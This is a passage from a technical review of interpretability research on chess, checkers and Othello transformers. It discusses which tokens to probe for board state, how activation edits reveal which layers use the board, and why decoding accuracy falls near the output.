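The attention heads and neurons that researchers have traced in Othello all work at move tokens, because Othello records contain only moves. Chess and checkers records also contain spaces, move numbers, full stops and half-written moves, so experimenters must choose which tokens to save activations from. This choice can matter far more than the late decline in accuracy. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, reading activations on both players' turns instead of one player's lowered a probe's accuracy by at least 12 points. Experimenters also have to decide where in a move to read, how to handle notation without delimiters, and which part of the game to sample.

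### One player's turns or both

Nanda and colleagues fit a single Othello probe to every ply, swapping the meanings of "mine" and "yours" from each ply to the next, whereas Karvonen treats separate probes for White's and Black's turns as a requirement of relative labels. A single probe works only if the same direction represents "my disc on D4" whichever player is to move. That is a reasonable assumption in Othello because the rules treat both players alike, and Nanda had already found that a probe fitted to odd moves worked fairly well on even ones.

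Using a single probe for both players' turns is riskier in chess than in Othello, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. A network could reuse one set of rules for both players by storing the board from the mover's side, with the ranks reversed on Black's turns. Karvonen and colleagues found an autoencoder direction that fits this idea. It was active for a knight on e7 when White was to move and for a knight on e2 when Black was to move, and they interpreted it as "opponent's knight, one square in front of the opponent's back rank". If the network stored the whole board this way, a single probe with fixed square names would need one direction for e2 on White's turns and another on Black's. A linear probe can't switch between directions, for the same reason that it can't compute black and white from "mine" and the side to move. Reversing the ranks in the labels on Black's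 turns would fix this.

This is one of thousands of directions, and Karvonen and colleagues call their interpretation of it subjective. Still, separate probes for each player's turns are safer in chess because they work whether or not the network reverses the board.

Karvonen's separate probes for White and Black, however, do not read equivalent tokens. The White probes read every full stop, as in "2.", and the Black probes read "every even" space, which, counting from zero, is the space after each White move. The Black probes therefore read the first token after a finished move, while the White probes read the third, after a space and a move number, or the fourth once the number has two digits. This difference alone could make the layer profiles for White and Black differ, but Karvonen plots only one line per network.

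### What the board is in the middle of a move

A chess board changes only when a move is complete, but a character-level network produces an activation vector at every character. The table covers part of the game "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", starting at Black's reply.

| Character | Last complete move | What can legally come next |
|---|---|---|
| e | 1.e4 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 1...e5 | a space |
| space | 1...e5 | 2 |
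| 2 | 1...e5 | a full stop |
| full stop | 1...e5 | the first character of any White move |
| N | 1...e5 | a, c, e, f or h |
| f | 1...e5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.Nf3 | a space |
| space | 2.Nf3 | the first character of any Black reply |

Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons for not probing every character. One is that there is no clear true board part-way through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3". An experimenter could label that token with the last complete position, but it is unclear whether a good network should still represent that position. After "N", White has committed to a knight move, and after "f", only one legal move remains, so a network could already represent the knight on f3. Scoring a probe against the old position would then count correct, up-to-date activations as errors.

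Their other reason is that linear probes find little board information at some characters. They don't name these characters or give any scores, but the right-hand column of the table suggests which ones they might be. The space after Black's move and the move number that comes next each have only one possible successor, which the network can predict without knowing where any piece stands. Training rewards board information at those tokens only indirectly, when attention passes it to a later token.

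### Why experimenters read the delimiter

Probing at the full stop avoids both problems. Black's move is over, so the true board is unambiguous. White can play any legal move, so the next character depends on the whole position.

A delimiter is also the first reliable sign that a move has ended. In the game records that Karvonen and colleagues print, kingside castling is "0-0" and queenside castling is "0-0-0". After "0-0", the king could be on either side of the board, and the next token shows which. Checkers has a similar case. A piece that jumps from square 7 to square 14 may stop there, written "7x14", or capture again, written "7x14x21". A probe on the last character of a move would therefore sometimes read a token at which the board is still ambiguous.

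Every full stop has the same embedding, so a probe at layer 0 can recover roughly how far the game has gone but not which moves the players made. An Othello move token, however, already identifies the latest square at layer 0. Probe accuracy in the first layers therefore depends on the token, and it may start lower for a chess network probed at full stops than for a network probed at move tokens, even if both compute the board in the same number of layers.

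Only one other study, *CheckersGPT* by Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), applies the convention to a new game. They trained character-level transformers on checkers and probed the last token before each move, taking this to be a full stop for one player and a space for the other. Their printed examples have a space after the full stop, as in "1. 10-15". If the training text did too, the full stop was one token too early. The probes use relative labels on the 32 playable squares. The table shows their accuracy in percent for three eight-block networks, assuming that layer 1 is the output of the first block.

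| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,607 human games | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| 16 million random games | 73.8 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| random weights | 74.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.7 |

After its peak, accuracy falls by 1.8 points in the network trained on human games and by 3.7 points in the one trained on random games. It falls by about 2 points in Karvonen's 8-block chess network, which is also probed at delimiters, and by about 0.1 points in ordinary Othello, where every token is a move. The late decline may therefore be larger at delimiters, perhaps because the network has to predict only one character there.

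The comparison is weak evidence for that because the game and the notation change along with the token. The checkers networks also track the board badly. The best probe on the network trained on human games closes only 45% of the gap between the score for a network with random weights and 100%, which leaves about four of the 32 squares wrong. The network trained on random games rarely continued a game legally, although its best probe scored slightly higher. Joshi and colleagues give one figure per layer and don't separate full stops from spaces.

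### "e2e4 e7e5", token by token

Toshniwal and colleagues dropped the delimiter from their UCI records with no loss of performance, so the network does not seem to need it to track the board. The delimiter seems to be a convenience for the experimenter, who would otherwise have to probe tokens that are parts of moves.

| Token | Board after the last complete move | Board with the chosen piece lifted | Who supplies the next token |
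|---|---|---|---|
| e2 | starting position | starting position, e2 empty | White |
| e4 | White pawn on e4 | the same | Black |
| e7 | White pawn on e4 | White pawn on e4, e7 empty | Black |
| e5 | pawns on e4 and e5 | the same | White |

After the token e2, the board is still in the starting position, because White hasn't finished moving and the pawn could go to e3 or e4. A network might already represent the pawn as gone from e2. A probe scored against the starting position could then lose one square in 64, or 1.6 percentage points, about as much as the late decline in chess.

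After the destination token e4, the board is settled and Black can play any legal move, so probing there is similar to probing at a full stop in PGN. However, the destination token itself shows that a piece now stands on e4, and the move may not be over. After "b7b8" in a promotion, for example, the type of the piece on b8 is still unspecified.

Counting is also an unreliable way to sort tokens when a game includes promotions. In UCI the turn normally changes every two tokens, but one promotion shifts the pattern for the rest of the game. An experimenter has to parse the moves to know which kind of token each vector belongs to.

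Origin tokens are awkward to probe, but they contain usable board information. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this by stopping a game after a move's origin square and checking which destination the network predicted. In one example they give the network "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6" followed by f1, where White has a bishop. The legal destinations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. Predicting g1 would suggest that the network had not tracked the piece type, since bishops can't move that way, and predicting g2 would suggest that it had not tracked the pawn there.

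They also trained networks on games with occasional piece letters inserted before moves, so that a prompt ending in "N" would test whether the network named a square with a knight on it. When the letter matched the type of piece that the player actually moved next, a network trained on 200,000 games always named a legal starting square, and one trained on 15,000 games did so 91.3% of the time. When the letter stood for another movable piece, the network trained on 200,000 games named a legal starting square 99.6% of the time. The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into the game, so memorised openings can't explain the scores.

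These prompts test much less of the board state than a board probe does. After f1, the network needs to represent what stands on f1 and what blocks its path, but not the far corner of the board. A network could therefore answer every such prompt correctly even if a 64-square probe at the same token scored poorly. A high probe score at a destination token also doesn't show that the board is still readable one token later.

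### What happens when one profile mixes several kinds of token

Davis and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of their probe training. In the main text, they save activations at the last five tokens of each game and train "the Probe" on them, which would mix origin and destination squares as well as both players' turns. In the appendix, they limit each probe to one phase of a move, which gives the five sets described earlier. The descriptions also differ on the number of training passes (15 and 20), so they may refer to different runs. The published layer profile has one value per layer, and Davis and colleagues don't state which phase it comes from or whether it is an average.

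The probe's accuracy favours the appendix's account. Karvonen's pooled probe scored 86% with colour labels. This probe reaches 95% with the same kind of labels, even though it is used on late positions, where a piece's square is a poorer guide to its colour. A pooled probe would probably not do that well unless this network, unlike Karvonen's, stores colour directly.

Even if every phase has its own probe, averaging the scores can distort the profile. Suppose token type i makes up a share wᵢ of the test set and has accuracy fᵢ(n) at layer n. The published curve is then

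F(n) = w₁f₁(n) + w₂f₂(n) + …

and its highest point can never exceed the weighted average of the separate peaks. It reaches that average only if all the token types peak at the same layer. As an invented example, let origin tokens score 97% at layer 6 and 93% at layer 9, and let destination tokens do the reverse. With equal shares, the average is 95% at both layers. The published peak would be two points too low, and two clear peaks would have become a plateau.

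The plateau in Davis and colleagues' profile might hold for every kind of token, or it might come from averaging profiles that rise and fall at different depths. If the published figure is a plain average over the five sets of probes, the promotion set also gets a fifth of the weight, even though promotions make up only about one token in a thousand.

A single probe trained on mixed tokens has to use the same direction for "white knight on f3" at every kind of token. If the network uses somewhat different directions at origin and destination squares, the shared probe scores lower than separate probes would at the same layer. The drop in accuracy would probably vary with depth, because the representation of the same fact can be close to the tokens' own embeddings in early layers and shaped by different next-token predictions in late ones. That would change the shape of the accuracy profile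 as well as its height.

The peak of a mixed profile is therefore hard to interpret. A low peak could mean that the network tracks the board poorly, that accuracy peaks at different layers for different tokens, or that one probe matrix can't work well for all tokens. Scoring the probes separately by token type would distinguish the last two cases from the first.

### How far into the game the token falls

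Nanda and colleagues plot the late-game drop in their Othello probes' accuracy move by move, without listing values. They also plot the share of positions in which no layer's probe gets all 64 squares right, and this share grows as the game goes on. They offer two explanations without choosing between them. The network may not compute a perfect board late in the game because simpler methods are enough to find the legal moves, or it may have learned those simpler methods because it struggles to compute the board.

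Some of the decline needs neither explanation, because the board fills up with discs, which are harder to read than empty squares. The relative-label probe at layer 7 mislabels roughly 0.75% of discs over a whole game. Suppose that rate never changed:

| | After move 10 | After move 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Discs on the board | 14 | 54 |
| Per-square accuracy | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Boards with no errors, if errors are independent | 90% | 67% |

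Accuracy would fall by half a point and imperfect boards would become three times as common, even though no disc had become harder to track. The numbers in the paper's text are not detailed enough to tell how much of the measured drop goes beyond this effect.

One of Nanda and colleagues' experiments is relevant to the cause of any further drop. They edited the board in the activations at positions after move 30 and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.112 errors, against 1.988 without the edit, which is close to the 0.10 they report for edits in general. The network evidently still uses its board late in the game, so it can't have replaced it entirely with simpler methods. A milder version of the first explanation remains possible, in which the network tolerates a few wrong squares because they rarely affect its predictions.

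The probe's errors could distinguish the two explanations. If the network's board is imperfect because predicting legal moves doesn't require every square, the errors should mostly fall on squares that no legal move depends on. If the network has difficulty computing the board, errors should be just as common on squares that do matter. For a related experiment, Nanda and colleagues already identify the set of squares that makes each move legal, so most of the method for this test exists.

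The stage of the game can also affect how probe accuracy changes across layers. In the first few moves, the correct board and the correct legal moves sometimes both appear at the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this is memorisation, since Othello has few openings. Including many early positions in the sample will therefore raise accuracy at the early layers, much as pieces on their starting squares do in chess.

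Unlike an Othello board, a chess board empties during the game, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right on half the squares at the start and on 81% when 12 pieces remain. Guessing that every piece is still on its starting square is nearly perfect in the opening but gets steadily worse. Probe accuracy in chess could therefore rise or fall late in the game, depending on which effect is larger. Neither Karvonen nor Davis and colleagues report accuracy by move number.

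Karvonen found that leaving out the first five moves did not change accuracy, but did not report leaving out the last five. In Othello, Nanda had left out both the first five and the last five.

### One profile for each kind of token

Karvonen, Davis and colleagues, and Joshi and colleagues each publish a single profile per network, with no breakdown by token type. A breakdown would not require a new network. In PGN, the board after Black's move remains the last complete board at six successive kinds of token: the last character of the move, the space, the last digit of the move number, the full stop, and the first two characters of a typical White move. Using the same games, positions and labels throughout, an experimenter could train a separate probe for each kind of token at each layer of Karvonen's 8-block network. That makes 54 probes, counting layer 0. Another 54 on a copy with random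 weights would give each token type its own baseline. Any difference between the six profiles would come from the token, because the boards would be identical.

The most useful comparison would be between probes at the last character of Black's move and at the full stop. Karvonen's probe at the full stop improves sharply at layer 6. If the probe at the last character reached the same accuracy at layer 4, the network would be computing the board at the move and copying it to the full stop later, and the published accuracy profile would partly measure the delay in copying. If accuracy rose at the same layer for both probes, the sixth block would be computing the board rather than copying it.

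Each probe could also be tested on the other token types. If a probe fitted at full stops does badly on spaces but a probe fitted at spaces does well there, the board would be present at both tokens but along different directions. A single probe fitted to all token types together would then understate how well the board can be decoded. If both probes do badly on spaces, the board cannot be decoded linearly there.

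Davis and colleagues could produce the equivalent for UCI with very little new work. They report that training takes about eight minutes per combination of layer and phase on a laptop graphics card, or about eight hours for all 12 layers and five phases. If the published table is based on those 60 sets of probes, reporting their scores separately would show whether the plateau from layer 6 to layer 8 holds for both origin and destination squares.

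## Which layers' board information drives the predicted move

A probe shows at which layers the board is readable, but not at which layers the network uses it to choose a move. To find out, researchers edit the board state encoded in the activations at a single layer and check whether the predicted moves change to match. In both chess and Othello, the best layers to edit tend to come slightly before the layer where probe accuracy peaks. Edits near the output work badly, even though probes still read the board well there. The network may no longer use the board in its last layers, but late edits can also fail for other reasons, and one set of chess results suggests that the last blocks do use it.

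### How an edit works and how researchers score it

The basic edit is the vector addition described earlier:

x′ = x + a·p

Here x is the residual-stream vector at some layer, p is the probe's direction for one label on one square, and a sets the strength. To delete a pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracts the direction for "my pawn on c2", so a is negative. The moves given to the network stay the same.

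Karvonen deletes the piece that the network was about to move, which makes the network's first choice illegal. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen samples five moves from the edited network according to their predicted probabilities and counts how many are legal on the board without that piece. The unedited 8-block network scores 41.0% on this test because it often moves the missing piece, so an edit that does nothing would score about the same. The natural ceiling is 99.8%, the unedited network's score on the real board.

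After the best edit of the 8-block network, which changes several layers, 90.4% of the sampled moves were legal on the edited board, but only 81.8% were legal on the real one. At least 8.6% of the moves were therefore legal only on the edited board, for example because a piece moved to the deleted piece's square. This means the network's score on this test can't be fully explained by it avoiding the deleted piece without treating that square as empty.

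Davis and colleagues use a similar score that needs no sampling, the total probability the network gives to all tokens that could continue a legal move on the edited board. This total averaged 0.41 without an edit and 0.888 with one. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length. The network's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of these cases and in 0.05% of cases with the probe's direction, so the effect comes from the direction and not from the disturbance itself.

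A probe can read the board well and still be useless for editing it. The probe that Davis and colleagues trained on a sparse autoencoder classified up to 88% of squares correctly, but its edits scored about 0.41, almost the same as making no edit.

### Single-layer edits in chess

Karvonen edited the 8-block network one layer at a time. The table compares the results with the probe accuracies stored in *chess_llm_interpretability*, which come from briefly trained probes.

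| Layer | Probe accuracy (%) | Moves legal on the edited board (%) | Points above or below no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 98.1 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 97.8 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 96.1 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

The best edit is most likely at layer 5, one layer before the probe's accuracy peaks. Because the layer numbering in Karvonen's caption is uncertain, as noted earlier, there is a small chance that it is at layer 4, two layers before the peak.

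Edits work best at layer 5, even though the briefly trained probe there gets about nine squares wrong per board. Probe accuracy is an average over the whole board, while an edit needs only one good direction, for a piece that the network is about to move. In the scores by piece, probes at the peak layers identified the mover's own pieces best. If the same is true at layer 5, the directions used for editing could already be accurate there.

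Davis and colleagues found that edits to their 12-block network had very little effect at the embedding and layer 1, began to work at layer 2, worked best at layers 3 to 7, and then became steadily less effective. Probe accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8. Davis and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy isn't a reliable measure of editing success. That is fair, but the two ranges overlap at layer 7, so the gap between them could be small.

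These results appear only in a plot, and the 0.888 average isn't enough to work out the individual values. If it covered the embedding and all 12 layers equally, and the first two each scored about 0.41, the other 11 would have to average about 0.975. That is implausible if the edits get worse after layer 7, so the average probably covers a different mix of layers, or edits made at several layers at once.

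### Single-layer edits in Othello

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes edits that replace the whole board instead of a single piece. The experimenters choose two possible next moves in a game and run the network on the game with the second move added. At one layer, they use an approximate inverse of the probe to change the activations to match the board after the first move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its move scores should now resemble those it gives after the first move. They measure this resemblance with cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

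The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. At the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probe classified 99.5% of squares correctly there. The paper suggests that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network mostly uses it there. The test is not very sensitive to small effects, though, because boards that differ by one move share many legal moves, so the similarity is fairly high before any edit.

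Baldwin ran a larger test of the same idea, with about 28,000 whole-board edits that each replaced the activation vector with one computed from a different game's board. Baldwin scored the edits by how much probability the network then gave to illegal moves. This error was lowest at layers 4 and 5, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6. After early edits, the encoded board mostly reverted to the real one. Baldwin suggests that late edits fail because the new vector lacks other information needed to work out the legal moves.

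Nanda tried single-layer edits in a few example games, reversing the direction for one disc at layer 5 (in this report's numbering). The first attempt worked well. In the first case that failed, editing one layer earlier gave good results, so the best layer can vary between positions. The edits were also only partly effective. Moves that should have become legal typically rose from a log probability of about −11 (roughly 0.002%) to about −4 (2%), compared with about −2 (14%) for moves that were already legal.

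| Network | Probe accuracy peaks at | Single-layer edits work best at |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, chess, 8 blocks | layer 6 | layer 5 |
| Davis and colleagues, chess, 12 blocks | layers 7–8 | layers 3–7 |
| Baldwin, Othello, 8 blocks | layer 6 | layers 4–5 |
| *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Othello, 8 blocks | layers 6–8 | middle layers |

### Why some experimenters edit several layers

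Li and colleagues expected single-layer edits to fail because later blocks would restore the real board. In one example they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and by layer 6 the network had restored its original color. They then repeated the edit at each later layer, and the network eventually stopped correcting it.

"Emergent World Representations" reports its best results from editing layers 4 to 8 in turn. On 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edited network made 0.12 errors per position (illegal moves predicted plus legal ones missed), compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Starting before layer 4 gave worse results, which the paper attributes to the shallow layers not yet having a reliable board. Starting too late was also worse because, although the probe could read the altered board,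 the network had too few blocks left to change its moves to match.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with plain vector addition at several layers. Errors averaged 0.10 when they flipped a disc, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with 2.73. The predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that the network may still use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that it may repair its computation afterwards, a behavior seen in language models and called the Hydra effect.

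Repeated edits show that the network uses the board somewhere in the edited range, but not at which layer. Single-layer edits can narrow this down, but an early edit fails if later blocks rebuild the real board and correct the move scores, even if the network normally uses the board at that layer. The poor results at layers 1 to 3 are therefore weak evidence about where the network uses the board.

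Single-layer edits can work despite repair. Karvonen's edit at layer 5 alone scored 85.5%, compared with 90.4% for an edit that most likely covered layers 5 to 8. The single-layer edit needed a larger strength, which may be how it outweighed the unedited information. Nanda suggests that dropout is another obstacle in Othello. The Othello network was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to store information redundantly. Karvonen trained the chess networks without dropout, and single-layer edits still worked best in the middle layers, so redundancy from dropout can't be the main cause of that pattern in chess.

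### Whether failed late edits mean the board is unused

An edit at the last layer would fail even if the network made perfect use of the board. After layer 8, only the output matrix remains. If U is that matrix, and if one ignores the final rescaling of the vector, the move scores after an edit are

U(x + a·p) = Ux + a·Up

The edit adds the same amount, a·Up, to the scores in every position. A fixed shift can't capture which moves become legal when an Othello disc flips, because that depends on the discs around it. For the same reason, a readable board at layer 8 has no direct role in working out the legal moves, which the network must have done earlier.

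This also means that the one-block Othello network described earlier may use its board, even though its moves didn't follow edits to it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* presents that result as evidence that shallow networks don't use the board, but this network had no later block to act on the edit. Its one block could have computed a rough board and used it within its own MLP, and the test would have missed it.

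The chess results suggest that the one block remaining after layer 7 uses the board information. Karvonen's edit at layer 7 scored 56.8%, 15.8 points above no edit. The edit at layer 8, which can only shift the output scores directly, gained 1.5 points, so most of the gain at layer 7 probably comes from the last block responding to the altered board. At layer 6, where the probe is most accurate and only two blocks remain, the edit still scored 77.2%.

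The differences between neighbouring layers roughly show how much each block contributes. An edit at layer 6 misses block 6 and scores 8.3 points less than an edit at layer 5. Missing block 7 as well lowers the score by another 20.4 points, and missing block 8 lowers it by a further 14.3. If the edits were equally clean at each layer, the last two blocks would account for most of the effect. This contradicts the idea that this network has finished using the board information by then.

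Another difficulty is that the network may have largely settled on its moves before the edit. Nanda and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, by checking how often the top-ranked move at each layer was legal:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked move is legal (%) | 78.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

These scores remain in the residual stream, so the blocks after a late edit would have to cancel them as well as compute new ones. This supports part of the original inference, because a network whose moves are nearly settled at layer 6 has little left to do with the board. But the late blocks could still use the board to make small corrections, which are hard to detect with an edit that has to overturn a settled choice.

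Baldwin's edits avoid this problem because they overwrite the whole vector, including any move scores already in it. Replacing the vector at layer 6 worked worse than replacing it at layer 4. It should have worked at least as well if the last two blocks could work out the legal moves from the board alone. So by layer 6 the network seems to rely on other information it has already computed, which could include partial results about which moves are legal. The test doesn't show whether the late blocks also use the board.

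A cleaner experiment would run block n + 1 on x + a·p but add its output to the original x, so that the edit changes only that block's input and never itself enters the residual stream. The change in the block's output would show how it uses the board, without the edit's effects on other blocks. None of these studies reports this test.

### Edit strength

Comparisons between layers are fair only if each edit uses the strength that suits its layer, and some of Karvonen's did not. An edit of strength zero scores 41.0%, so a search over strengths that included zero should never score below that, apart from sampling noise. The edits at layers 1 and 2 scored 7.7% and 23.0%, so they were too strong and damaged the network's predictions. Karvonen doesn't list the strength used at each layer and did not search exhaustively.

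Davis and colleagues used one strength setting, 0.5, at every layer and multiplied it by the length of the activation vector after layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Before any learned rescaling, that length is at most √768, or about 28, however long the original vector is, so the edit is about 14 units long at every layer. If the residual stream gets longer with depth, as a sum of many outputs usually does, the same edit is relatively weaker in the later layers, and that alone would make late edits look less effective.

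The right strength also depends on the stage of the game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested strengths from 0 to 2 on a 12-block chess network, probably the same one. They found that the best strength at move x is about

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

The formula gives a strength of 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second, and almost exactly 0.3 from the fifth onwards. With a well-chosen strength, edits succeeded 92% of the time after the first move, but success fell quickly outside a narrow range. By this formula, the 0.5 that Davis and Sukthankar used is too strong for most positions. But they don't state which layers they edited, and an edit to a single layer may need more strength than an edit to several.

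Baldwin found similar evidence in Othello by editing a different feature, the direction that records whose turn it is. Edits at later layers had to be stronger. Baldwin suggests that the edit works by making the network recompute the board, which becomes harder once that computation is nearly complete.

Better tuning would probably not remove the late decline in chess. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move and kept whichever worked, the success rate rose to about 98%, from 92% with the best fixed strength. This gain of about six points is an upper limit for those edits, since it relies on knowing the outcome. The drop from layer 5 to layer 7 is 28.7 points, so tuning would have to help much more at layer 7 to close it. But the drop from layer 5 to layer 6 is only 8.3 points, so with equal tuning, layer 6 might be the best layer for editing, as it is for reading.

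### Late in the game

Near the end of an Othello game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the complete board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer at which the top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The result held when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. In these positions, the correct moves can't depend on the last improvements to the board, because those happen in later layers.

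*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* suggests that its late-game edits had a weak effect because the network may rely only on surface statistics by then, as there are fewer ways for the game to continue. This is unlikely, because the late-game edits by Nanda and colleagues, described earlier, changed the predicted moves almost as reliably as their edits did overall. Nanda and colleagues edited several layers, while the weaker edits covered only one, so repair by later blocks could explain the difference.

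Nanda and colleagues suggest two ways the network could predict moves in early layers and still respond to edits of its board state. It may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, only some of which use the board state. Or it may make an initial prediction with simpler rules in the early layers and refine it with the board state later, in which case the late layers use the board state even when the initial prediction was already right.

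## Why decoding accuracy falls near the output

Before the output, probe accuracy drops by about 0.1 points for relative labels in Othello, about two points in chess, and almost three points when a nonlinear probe decodes black and white from Othello-GPT. Four explanations are plausible, and several could apply to the same network.

| Explanation | What happens near the output | What probes should show |
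|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The last blocks write move scores into the vector, which cancel or drown out the board | Accuracy falls on all squares and with all labels while move predictions improve |
| Selective keeping | Only the squares that affect the next move stay readable | Accuracy falls on irrelevant squares and holds on relevant ones |
| Change of format | The whole board is still there, but in a form that the probe reads badly | The size of the fall depends on the labels and the type of probe |
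| Probe artefact | The activations change in size or spread, so the same training recipe produces a worse probe | The fall shrinks with rescaling, more data or longer training |

### What a block can remove

A transformer block can't delete anything directly. It adds a vector u to the one already there, so in the last block of an 8-block network x₈ = x₇ + u. If w is a probe's direction for some label, then

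w·x₈ = w·x₇ + w·u

The earlier probe's reading stays the same unless the update u that later layers add has a component along the probe's direction w. That component might cancel the reading, or it might be unrelated information that happens to lie along w and acts as noise. A new probe trained at layer 8 is harder to disrupt, because training can find another direction that avoids the noise.

If the update u that the block adds to x₇ were linear, u = Mx₇, then x₈ would equal (I + M)x₇. If I + M is invertible, the probe W(I + M)⁻¹ gives the same scores on x₈ as W gives on x₇. So the best linear probe can only get worse if the block is nonlinear, adds information from other tokens, or maps some directions to zero.

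The final vector also has enough room to keep the board state. Othello-GPT's output matrix has about 60 rows, one per move, and multiplies a vector of 512 numbers, so at least 450 dimensions don't affect the product. A complete board needs at most 128 dimensions, two for each square, and could fit entirely within those. The network rescales the final vector to a standard size before computing the scores, so leftover board information makes the scores slightly smaller. Training therefore favors removing it, but only weakly.

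*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, a transformer language model gives different prompts different activation vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the activations therefore determine the input, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to the network's output probabilities, but notes that the proof assumes real numbers, while real networks use finite precision.

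Othello-GPT has the same basic design as GPT-2, so the result probably applies to it. If so, the vector at layer 8 determines the list of moves, which determines the board, so no layer would strictly lose the board. Even the predicted probabilities would identify the game, because two move orders that lead to the same position should ideally produce identical predictions but produce slightly different ones in a real network.

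This rules out only the most literal form of replacement. The theorem also applies to a network with random weights, from which probes recover little more than which squares are occupied. Differences far too small for any probe to learn from still count as information. The board can become easier or harder to read with depth, and the four explanations are about that change.

### Evidence that the last blocks turn boards into moves

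The logit lens, which applies the output matrix at each layer, shows when Othello-GPT's predictions take shape. Nanda and colleagues found that the top-ranked move was illegal 21.5% of the time at layer 1 and 0.1% at layer 8. Applying the same matrix to a network with random weights gives an illegal move 85.6% of the time. Blocks 2 to 5 each remove between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining errors, while blocks 6 to 8 each remove about 70% or more.

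Board accuracy follows the opposite pattern. With relative labels, blocks 6 and 7 each remove about a third of the remaining errors, and block 8 removes none. The network therefore works mostly on moves in the blocks where board accuracy stops improving, as replacement predicts. But board accuracy has barely fallen by then, so the vector seems able to hold both kinds of information.

Cao and colleagues found another sign that the same vector holds both the board state and the legality of moves. At layer 6, where linear probes classify more than 99% of squares correctly, other linear probes accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones. The directions for "legal" and "illegal" are nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.83.

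The idea that later blocks replace the board with move scores fits late-game positions even less well. From about move 30, as described earlier, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. In those positions, the decoded board becomes more accurate after the moves are already right, so the later blocks can't simply be overwriting it.

#### What sparse autoencoders find at each depth

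Sparse autoencoders give a different view because nobody chooses in advance what they should find. He and colleagues trained one on the output of every attention layer and MLP in their six-block Othello network:

| Part of the network | Common features |
|---|---|
| Block 1 | the square just played, sometimes with the disc it flipped |
| MLPs of blocks 2 to 4 | more features for the latest move |
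| Blocks 2 to 5 | the contents of single squares, such as "opponent's disc on F1" |
| Block 6, attention | empty squares |
| Block 6, MLP | legal moves |

The legal-move features in the last MLP directly raise the scores of the corresponding moves. The order in which features appear is consistent with the model converting moves to a board state and then back to moves. These autoencoders only show what each part adds to the vector, so the disc-ownership features from blocks 2 to 5 may still be intact after block 6, even though it adds few of its own.

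Autoencoders trained on the residual stream itself are better suited to that question. Du and colleagues used them on an 8-block network and kept the 50 directions from each training run that best identified a square's contents. At layer 1, these directions mostly identified the contents of corner and edge squares. At layers 2 and 4, more of them tracked central squares, where discs flip often, though edge squares remained prominent.

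In an online discussion, people who had trained similar autoencoders on Othello networks compared results. One rarely found single-square directions in the later layers, where directions tended to represent several neighbouring squares at once, and found more in the middle layers. Another found the most at layer 3 of a separately trained network, with up to 30 accurate single-square directions, though it is unclear whether they counted layers from zero. A third participant pointed out that linear probes nevertheless become more accurate with depth.

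These findings are compatible. An autoencoder has a limited number of directions, and training assigns them to whatever makes up most of the vector, whereas a linear probe is trained only to predict its label, however small that label's share. If late blocks add a lot of move information, the autoencoder can lose its features for single squares while a probe still decodes those squares accurately. The board therefore probably becomes a smaller part of the vector near the output, which doesn't mean that the network discards it.

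#### Where the last attention heads look

Attention patterns change at the same depth. Most heads in the first six blocks attend to one player's moves, but few do in the last two. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found that a little over two of the eight heads in block 7 attend only to the first token. In block 8, about two attend to the first token and about two to the last token or the one before it.

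The first token records only which of four equivalent opening moves Black chose, so it can't supply the current board. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even a head that needs no information from other tokens has to attend somewhere, and the first token may be a harmless place. Heads that attend to the latest token add little information from earlier moves. Both patterns suggest that the last blocks have largely finished collecting information and are transforming what each token already has. The paper also suggests that the board representation is mostly complete by about layer 5.

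#### Chess predictions through the layers

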